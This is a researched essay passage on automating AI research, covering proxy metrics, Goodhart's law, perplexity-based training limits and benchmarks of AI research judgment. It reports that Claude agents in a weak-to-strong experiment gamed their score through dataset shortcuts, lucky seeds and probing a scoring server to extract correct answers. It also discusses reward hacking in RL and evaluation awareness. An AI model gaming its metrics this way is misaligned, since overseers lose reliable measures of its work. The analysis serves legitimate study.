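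Choosing experiments is also different from choosing the problem. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

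Chen and colleagues' survey describes an AI system that ran a model's post-training for several weeks with similar help. People had set its objective and the range of changes it could try. The system scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000. These results support Anthropic's claim for work inside a well-defined problem, including the choice of experiments, but people still chose the problems.

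Outside evidence also suggests that research at Anthropic has sped up while people still set its direction, but METR's estimate of a twofold speedup is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but much of its evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where cheap checks should help most. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't examine it.

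The step in Anthropic's argument from "incremental" to "easy to check" is weaker than it looks, because incremental progress consists of small gains, which take the most runs to distinguish from noise. Making something larger to see what breaks also requires large runs. AI systems can do the work, but the experiments may still be slow and expensive.

The other is that most of the steps may be incremental while much of the progress comes from a few large ideas. It would take nearly 30 compounding improvements the size of Karpathy's 11% to match the 29-fold advantage of transformers over LSTMs. If progress is concentrated in this way, automating the work between the large ideas would help less than the number of steps suggests. This doesn't strongly support the verification argument, though, because transformers showed a clear advantage even in modest tests, so recognizing their value wasn't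 the hard part once someone had proposed them.

Experiments help least with noticing that a whole line of work is no longer worthwhile. Chen and colleagues call it "frame lock-in" when a process keeps making measurable progress on the wrong question. They cite a study in which a record of earlier failures sped up agents' work on open-ended tasks but could also stop a capable agent from trying a different approach. Anthropic's experience suggests that deciding which work is worthwhile is becoming more important, because its employees now produce far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

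### How much of AI research the reply covers

Anthropic's figure for direction-setting implies that the reply covers more than 90% of the work in AI research. That is probably too high, because this share includes ambiguous results and decisions about runs that nobody can repeat. The reply covers some steps of the research cycle better than others. Writing and testing code are easy to check. Proposing changes needs little judgment when a lab can try hundreds of them. The reply only partly covers deciding which changes to keep, since small runs correctly identified the better dataset in about 80% of comparisons, and much less is known about larger models. Choosing the problem and committing to a full-scale run still depend on judgment.

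The reply therefore seems to cover well over half of AI research by working hours, although no one has measured this directly. Premise 3 is false if it means that most of the work is hard to check, but it could still be true of the few decisions that direct the rest. Premise 4 fails for problems that a lab can study with small, repeatable runs, as long as the scores still measure what the lab wants when agents optimize for them.

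## Metrics in place of judgment

Agents that run hundreds of small experiments need a score to decide which changes to keep. If the score reliably rises when models get better, a self-improvement loop could run without further judgment. The score might be a model's loss on text it hasn't seen, its result on a benchmark, or an index that combines many benchmarks. These are all proxy metrics, measurable scores that stand in for what a lab wants but may not track it. Patel thinks existing metrics are good enough to drive AI research, while Wu thinks most of the effort is in defining one that an AI system can't game. Whether a metric is good enough depends largely on how well it still tracks what the lab wants when agents select on it heavily.

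### Light and heavy selection

Suppose that the quality of proposed changes follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A metric measures quality exactly, except that one proposal in 10,000 exploits a fault that adds 10 to its score. Across all proposals, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.995, so a lab that checked the metric this way would consider it nearly perfect. The lab then adopts whichever proposal has the highest score:

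| Number of proposals | Chance that the winner exploits the fault | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 1.5 |

The winner's score keeps rising down the table, but its quality peaks and then falls. With 100,000 proposals, about ten exploit the fault and the lab in effect picks the best of those ten, so it does no better than if it had tested only ten proposals.

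In this example, exploits turn up by accident. An agent that sees its scores can also search for exploits, which makes them far more common. In general, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model played the part of human raters. The researchers trained smaller reward models to imitate its verdicts, then optimized a language model against the imitations. As they optimized harder, the imitation's score kept rising, while the original's score rose, levelled off and fell. When the language model produced $n$ answers and the imitation picked the best, the gain in the original's score followed

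$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Here $d$ is the amount of optimization, measured by how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors offset that improvement. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, quality peaks when the imitation picks from about 150 answers, and picking from 24 million would be no better than taking the first answer. For reinforcement learning, the curve was $d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$, which also rises and then falls. Larger imitations allowed more optimization before quality fell.

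Later work showed that the effect of harder optimization depends on the type of error in the score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that when errors are independent of quality and very large ones are sufficiently rare, harder optimization can keep raising quality. When very large errors are more common, the score can rise without limit while quality stays where it began. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and used the lowest of their scores, which almost eliminated the decline in quality when picking the best of many answers. But Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that such ensembles reduce the problem without eliminating it, because all the models share some errors.

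In all of this work, the researchers could compare the proxy with a more trustworthy score and see where quality peaked. A lab with only the proxy would see it rise and have no reason to stop optimizing.

### Agents that study weak supervision

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 experiment at Anthropic by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, is the best test so far of research agents working towards a metric. It gave a team of AI agents a problem from AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, so researchers study a stand-in, in which a weak model supervises the training of a strong one.

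Their score was the "performance gap recovered". If $A$ is the accuracy of the strong model after the weak one has supervised it, then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A - A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{weak}}}.$$

A performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0 matches the weak model's accuracy, and a PGR of 1 matches the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If those accuracies are 60% and 80%, a method that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

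The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion, small enough for each training run to take under two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers produced the human result, a PGR of 0.23, by tuning four published methods.

Then nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, took over. Each worked in its own isolated environment, but they shared findings on a forum and could copy one another's code. They proposed ideas, trained models and submitted predictions to a separate server, which returned a score. In five days, or 800 hours of combined work, they reached 0.97, at a cost of about $22 per agent-hour.

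The comparison somewhat favoured the agents, because they started with the researchers' versions of the published methods and could submit unlimited predictions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the unlimited submissions in effect turned the test data into tuning data, so some of the 0.97 may reflect fitting to that test. To find out how much, they applied the best method to mathematics and coding tasks, changing only its settings. Import AI (2026) quotes a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human result. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

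Wen and colleagues tested only one of the agents' methods at production scale, a method that had scored 0.78. They adapted it and used it to train Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own systems. The improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect this was partly because they tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences. One failed transfer is weak evidence about the other methods, but it shows that a high score on small models was not enough to predict success on a large one.

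### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found several ways to raise their score without making weak supervision work. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer was usually correct. On the coding task, they worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which of those models tended to be right. They also wrote and ran tests for the code, which gave them the answers without using either the weak or the strong model. An agent could train the same method with many random seeds, keep the luckiest result and build on it.

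In the most elaborate trick, agents extracted the correct answers from the scoring server. An agent changed its prediction on one test question, left all the others alone, and checked whether the score went up or down. In a test of 1,000 questions with the floor and ceiling from the example above, one more correct answer raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and the PGR by 0.005. The server's scoring has no noise, so even this tiny change shows which prediction was correct. The agents used this method on the five questions they were least sure about.

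The researchers had worked hard to prevent such tricks. For instance, they had balanced the right and wrong answers at each level of difficulty and kept the correct answers out of the agents' reach. But none of them had predicted these tricks, and when they fixed the faults they knew of, the agents found new faults. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

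Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in this kind of research is shifting from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations, which supports Wu. But they report that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have. People could still understand the agents' methods, though Wen and colleagues expect that to change if developers train future systems only for results.

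Based on the experiment, Wen and colleagues suggest that a research team may need diversity more than taste, because unappealing ideas sometimes beat elegant ones in tests. However, some of the diversity came from people, who assigned the agents different starting directions. Without these assignments, the agents soon crowded into a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score.

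### Perplexity as a measure of progress

The tricks in the April experiment exploited a score that people had built for one problem. Loss on unseen text is a much broader metric and looks harder to fool. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that really came next at position $i$, then over $n$ tokens

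$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}.$$

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were picking at random among four tokens. Lower is better for both, and they always rank models in the same order.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for using perplexity to compare AI developers and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. He published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on unseen code from the company's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster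 since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. In a passage of the proposal quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Pachocki predicts further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. A falling loss can therefore show that models are improving without showing what new capabilities they have.

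Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes them in detail in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

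One is that pretraining loss leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. Kaplan compares it with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
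| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses can be compared only between models from the same company. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from outside pretraining.

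Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress perplexity leaves out. He fitted the capability index of 19 open-weight reasoning models to their base models' perplexity and their release dates. Among models with equal perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. About half of the progress (range 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

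Kaplan's second concern is that a company could easily make its loss look worse to stay within a limit. It could, for example, change how the learning rate falls at the end of training or train partly towards a different objective. The company would give up little, because customers don't pay for low loss. To look worse on a broad capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but they might find it much harder to tell whether an unusual tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, was a trick or a legitimate design choice.

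Even accurate figures can mislead. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead, as Ivanov in effect did, removes this difference.

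Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining would push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each with its own scoring method, and a flaw in one can teach a model to pursue scores instead of the intended goal. He reports that in a family of four Claude models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in an automated alignment audit, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. He calls this result preliminary, partly because the model with the lowest misalignment score was also the most aware that it was being tested.

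### What the exchange means for a self-improvement loop

Pachocki and Kaplan were discussing a limit, which gives companies a reason to make their loss look high. In a self-improvement loop, the agents are trying to lower the loss, so Kaplan's point about easy gaming doesn't directly apply. A high loss is easy to fake, but the main way to get a low one on unseen text is to predict the text well. A leak can also lower the loss, as with the bug Sengupta found that let a model see the text it was meant to predict. So can a narrow choice of text. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that OpenAI measured its loss on code, which recent models train on more heavily. In open models, though, Ivanov found that the choice between code, web pages and other text made little difference.

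A bigger problem is that loss does not capture some gains. A loop that selected only on pretraining loss would keep GPT-4.5 and discard o3, and so would miss reinforcement learning for reasoning, the most important advance of that period. A lab could use loss for changes to pretraining and other scores for everything afterwards, but it would then depend on scores that agents have learned to game.

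Still, both companies made rapid progress with imperfect metrics. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 had the lowest loss of any Claude model, at 0.225, and the highest capability index, at 186.3. But the two measures sometimes rank models differently. An internal model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a lower index (175.8 against 177.4). A lab that uses both measures will notice such a conflict, and someone then has to decide which measure to trust.

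### Hidden tests, many metrics and new questions

The usual defence against gaming is to hide the test. This works well if the lab rarely uses the test. Each score reveals a little about the answers, and choosing the best of many scores also rewards luck. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 questions and a lab submits 1,000 equally good models, each of which would get 80% right on average. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 84%, and all of the apparent gain will vanish on a new test.

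A lab can reduce the leakage by returning a score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin. That would have stopped Anthropic's agents from extracting answers one question at a time, but not from using the shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data. Wen and colleagues found that methods built on those shortcuts also did well on the separate test questions. The researchers had chosen these questions to differ from the training questions, but both sets contained the same pattern. They recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets, which requires someone to build datasets without the old ones' faults.

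Another defence is to use many metrics at once. The Epoch Capabilities Index is an example. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out the method behind it. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and the expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

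Fitting this to many results at once puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale, as long as their benchmarks overlap.

Combining scores makes gaming harder, but averages give less protection than they seem to. If a change uses a trick to raise one of forty benchmarks by 30 points, the simple average rises by 0.75 points. A loop choosing among small improvements would select that change over a genuine improvement that raises every benchmark by half a point. Requiring that no benchmark falls, or judging each change by its worst result, blocks tricks that sacrifice one ability for another, but such strict rules also reject good changes. If each of twenty benchmarks has an independent 5% chance of showing a fall through noise alone, a rule against any fall will wrongly reject 64% of harmless changes.

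The metrics also have to be weighed against each other. If a change makes a model better at mathematics but slightly worse at following instructions, whether to keep it depends on what the model is for, and measurement cannot settle that. Lambert's complaint that agents do well on single metrics while the best researchers balance many applies here.

Labs can also replace their tests, and eventually they have to. In the formula above, with a slope of 1, a model whose capability matches a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of capability raises its score to 73%. For a model five units above the difficulty, the same gain raises the score from 99.3% to 99.8%, too little to guide a search. Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so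 a score much above 93% would be suspicious. AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

Tests of research ability are becoming obsolete faster. CORE-Bench asks a model to reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. Anthropic reports that AI systems' scores rose from about 20% to near the maximum within fifteen months. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview was close to the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. By November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had described the problem.

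Replacing test material takes much more work for some metrics than for others. For loss, a lab needs only text that people wrote after the model's training data ends, and people are always writing more. For long research tasks, experts have to write new problems, check that they are solvable and work out how to score them, which takes longer for harder problems.

### How serious is the problem?

Designing a metric is a clear example of research that is hard to check. A lab can compare a new metric with past results and test it on fresh data, but neither check shows how the metric will behave under heavier selection than anyone has yet applied. The metric with a correlation of 0.995 would have passed any ordinary check, and a careful team at Anthropic failed to foresee how its own agents would cheat.

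Researchers also can't tell from a metric itself when it has become the wrong one. Chen and colleagues point out that their classification of self-improving systems takes the objective as given and doesn't record whether it is still the right one. Pretraining loss was an excellent guide until reinforcement learning began to supply much of the progress. Someone had to recognize that reinforcement learning was making models better without improving pretraining loss.

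However, a lab has to judge metrics far less often than it judges proposals. Nine agents worked for 800 hours using one scoring rule. Even if people must design every metric, they can direct far more research than they could by reviewing each result. They can also often recover from mistakes. Wen and colleagues discovered the tricks, fixed some of the faults and still came away with a method that worked on new tasks. Both points seriously weaken premise 4 of the verification argument, which holds that experiments and metrics can't make up for missing judgment. Metrics replace most of the individual judgments, although the few that remain matter more.

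Those remaining judgments could still limit the pace of research if metrics become less reliable with use. Suppose a team needs four weeks to build a metric, and agents can run 1,000 experiments on it before its faults dominate the results. One team can keep up with 250 experiments a week, but a lab running 2,500 a week needs ten teams. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because repairing a metric takes less work than building one, and some metrics can be renewed automatically with new text. But the demand for new metrics still grows with the speed of research, and it grows fastest for long, open-ended tasks, where new tests take the most work. Whether this becomes a lasting bottleneck depends mainly on whether AI systems can learn to design and repair the metrics themselves, which is a question about premise 5.

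## Can AI systems learn research judgment?

Premise 5 of the verification argument is a forecast that AI systems won't learn research judgment fast enough to replace the people who now choose problems, metrics and large training runs. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring this ability, separates strategic taste, or choosing what to work on, from tactical taste, or choosing how to do it. A researcher uses strategic taste to decide whether a new training method deserves a year of work, and tactical taste to decide what to try next when a training run keeps crashing. Tactical decisions get much more feedback. A bad guess about a crash usually fails within minutes, but nobody may ever learn that a neglected method would have worked.

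### Two forecasts

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire. Earlier models couldn't explain why a joke is funny and later ones could, even though no automatic test exists for whether such an explanation is good.

Developers can also train models for judgment directly, using researchers' opinions or the results of experiments as training data. If each of five researchers picks the better of two proposals 87% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A model that learned to predict the majority's choice could therefore judge better than any one of them. An agent that records a prediction before each small training run can also learn from every result, and a lab may carry out thousands of such runs.

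The pessimistic forecast starts from the observation that reinforcement learning brought current models large gains in mathematics and programming because computers could grade the answers. A choice of research direction is harder to grade because it may take a year to produce results, which also depend on later decisions and luck. Suppose a good choice raises a project's chance of success from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a lab would need results from about 385 projects that made the choice and 385 that didn't. Researchers' opinions are available much sooner, but a model trained on them would also learn any mistakes the whole field makes.

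Anthropic accepts that the pessimists could be right. In one of its scenarios, progress stalls because more compute and data don't produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and progress resumes only with a new idea. Anthropic considers this scenario unlikely because every ability it can measure, including softer ones such as code quality, has kept improving.

### Does training on checkable problems carry over?

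Much of the disagreement is about transfer, meaning whether a model that learns to reason about problems with checkable answers also gets better at problems without them. If it does, the shortage of feedback matters much less.

Code quality is a useful case because tests capture only part of it. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the maintainers' tests. METR staff then examined 15 attempts by hand and found none that a maintainer could have accepted without further work, because the attempts lacked tests of their own, had poor documentation or were hard to maintain. The attempts that passed had these faults about as often as the ones that failed. Code that worked therefore didn't seem more likely to be good in other ways, although only four of the 15 attempts had passed.

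The gap then narrowed quickly. Many Anthropic employees thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. On the company's most open-ended tasks, in which the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded. But even if the true gain was smaller, code quality, which tests measure poorly, improved within about a year. It isn't clear that transfer caused the improvement. Engineers can accept or correct code within minutes, so feedback on code quality is far quicker than feedback on a research direction.

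Evidence from philosophy is less encouraging. Developers teach models to reason at length before answering, largely by training them on checkable problems. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) had models rate critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, AI safety and other subjects, and found that reasoning at length didn't typically help. This suggests that the skill models learn from checkable problems doesn't fully carry over to judging conceptual arguments.

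Comparisons across many tasks haven't settled whether AI agents do better on tasks that are easy to check. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested whether simple properties of tasks, including how easy they are to check, explain where agents do well. It found almost no support for any of them, but attributes this mostly to weaknesses in its data and method. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are more checkable. METR's tasks were also easier, so the difference may have little to do with checking.

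### Choosing the next step

The best evidence that tactical judgment is improving comes from records of Anthropic researchers who worked with Claude on open-ended problems between January and March 2026. One typical problem was to find out why a model had scored badly on a benchmark. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher went in a wrong direction before the session recovered. It showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the first model's idea or the researcher's was better.

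Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The 13-point rise is roughly twice its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments at which the researchers had gone wrong, so winning half of the comparisons doesn't make a model as good as they are. A model would presumably win less often at moments where the researcher had chosen well. If, for example, a researcher goes wrong at one decision in ten, and a model wins 64% of the comparisons at those moments but only 20% at the others, then a model that made every decision would improve on the researcher's choice about 24% of the time. At those win rates, researchers would have to go wrong at more than two decisions in three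 before the model won half of all comparisons. A low win rate where the researcher chose well wouldn't necessarily mean that the model's advice was bad, because even a perfect adviser can only match a researcher who has already found the best choice.

The judge's assessments are also uncertain because nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The judge had the results of the researcher's choice but could only estimate what the alternative would have produced. It may have favored suggestions that resembled the researcher's eventual solution, even if others would have worked as well. It may also have overrated suggestions from a related model, as verifiers often do. If newer Claude models resemble the judge more closely than older ones do, this bias could account for some of the improvement.

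The test is still realistic, since the moments came from real work and the right move wasn't obvious. A model that wins 64% of the comparisons at moments when a researcher does poorly could be a valuable second opinion, as long as the researcher can tell when to take its advice.

### Choosing between research proposals

Strategic judgment is harder to test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 questions based on real research proposals and had it write 135 new proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

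Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% among judgments they made with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time on these pairs.

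Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, chose it 60% of the time, and none of the others did clearly better than chance. Even the 60% may be partly luck, because if 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average. There is some evidence of real ability, because Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. But the result for Claude Opus 5, a later model from the same company, was consistent with guessing.

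Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs of proposals that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs. Showing models examples of researchers' preferences helped some models and not others. Models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked rather than to judge the proposal itself.

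*TASTE* measures first impressions, because neither the people nor the models had much chance to think. A reader on the forum LessWrong calculated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and pointed out that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. People deciding whether to spend a year on a project would read the earlier work and perhaps run a small experiment. It isn't known whether the gap between people and models would grow or shrink if both did so.

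The low agreement between researchers is also a problem for premise 5. If experienced people can barely agree on which proposal is better, AI systems may not need much judgment to match them. However, all the proposals came from one model, so many may have been close in quality. The best researchers in a field may also judge much better than these ten did.

### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

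METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. This length has doubled roughly every four months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to account for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the task lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Progress on these tasks is therefore well established, but most of them have answers that a computer can check.

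In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks, including some that require judgment. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR researchers scored the designs. This skill matters for self-improvement because agents can exhaust old evaluations or learn to game them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if a design could meet the bar without being useful. Together they suggest fast improvement from a low starting point, though only METR's own researchers graded the task.

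In another of the tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably came from the dataset of conceptual critiques, which METR (2026) had already used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5. Experts rated the dataset's 951 critiques on criteria that included how central the attacked issue is and how well the attack succeeds. No experiment can show that such a rating is right, so models are scored on how well they agree with the experts, and a model would lose marks for finding a real fault that the experts had overlooked.

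Newsroom America also reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks, and that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Coming up with research

The ability to judge proposals is easier to test than the ability to produce good ones, but self-improvement needs both. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them in four research areas, and compared these with papers that researchers published in 2026. The models chose the same kinds of problems and methods as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches.

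This could mean that the models had found good ideas that people had missed. *IdeaTaste* tested this by having experts compare AI proposals with the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Those that resembled no human paper did worst. The comparison probably favoured the humans, because people usually publish an idea after finding that it works, and nobody had tried the models' ideas. Experts may also mark down an approach because it is unfamiliar. Even so, the results are evidence that models can find active research areas more easily than promising ways to make progress in them.

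The study Salvaggio cites, of agents and unpublished NeurIPS papers, comes closer to real research because the agents had to carry out the work as well as propose it. They handled the engineering but not the decisions that called for judgment. They couldn't have looked up the answers, since the papers were unpublished. But the graders had written the papers themselves and had spent months thinking about the problem in one way, so they may have been hard on a different approach. The agents also received their research questions from people, so the study provides little evidence about whether they could have chosen good ones.

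### Testing a judge that is better than its examiners

All of these tests need a right answer to compare the models' answers with, and none has a perfect one. The next-step test uses the opinion of a Claude model, and TASTE uses the opinions of researchers. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses peer reviewers' scores for 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. *IdeaTaste* uses what researchers did next, which reflects what was popular or feasible as well as what was good.

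If the examiners make mistakes, even a perfect judge will get less than full marks. Let $x$ be the chance that an examiner picks the better of two proposals and $a$ the chance that the judge does. If their errors are independent, the chance that they agree is

$$\text{agreement} = ax + (1-a)(1-x).$$

If two equally good researchers agree 77% of the time, as in TASTE, each would be right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore score 87%, and Fable 5's score of 60% would mean it is right about 64% of the time. On these assumptions, a judge somewhat better than the researchers would score above 77%, but a judge could score above 87% only by learning to copy their errors.

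The assumption that researchers' errors are independent is the weak point, because researchers read the same papers and follow the same fashions. Suppose they all prefer the worse proposal in 15 pairs out of 100 and the better one in the other 85. A judge that always chose the better proposal would score 85%, while one that had learned the researchers' shared preferences would score 100%. A lab that trusted this test would choose the wrong judge, and asking more researchers wouldn't help.

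A lab could test research judgment against results by having a person and a model each choose research ideas, carrying out both sets and counting the successes. If 30% of the person's choices succeeded and 40% of the model's, the lab would need about 350 ideas from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing that many ideas is easy with ten-minute training runs but infeasible with full-scale ones. A lab can therefore find out whether a model judges small experiments better than its staff do, and if so could let it take over that work. For the largest decisions, a model might be the better judge for years before anyone could demonstrate it.

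That delay supports premise 5, but it matters only if the lab insists on proof. Human researchers don't prove their judgment this way either. Companies promote researchers whose smaller projects turned out well and trust them with larger ones. They could do the same with an AI system, at the risk that good judgment about small experiments doesn't carry over to large ones.

### How fast is AI judgment catching up?

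Whether premise 5 holds depends on whether judgment is behind other abilities by a fixed time or is improving more slowly than they are. Suppose that checkable skills double every four months and that judgment is now a year behind, at one-eighth of their level. If judgment also doubles every four months, it will reach the present level of checkable skills in one year. If it doubles only once a year, it will take three years, and checkable skills will have doubled nine times by then.

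Nobody can yet measure judgment on such a scale, but the evidence suggests the answer depends on the kind of judgment. Code quality rose from clearly below human level to roughly human level within about a year, and the next-step test shows a substantial gain in five months. Feedback on both is fairly quick. METR's ratings of evaluation design also rose within a year but were still low. TASTE shows no clear trend across models released over about ten months. Apart from Fable 5, the later models did no better than the earlier ones.

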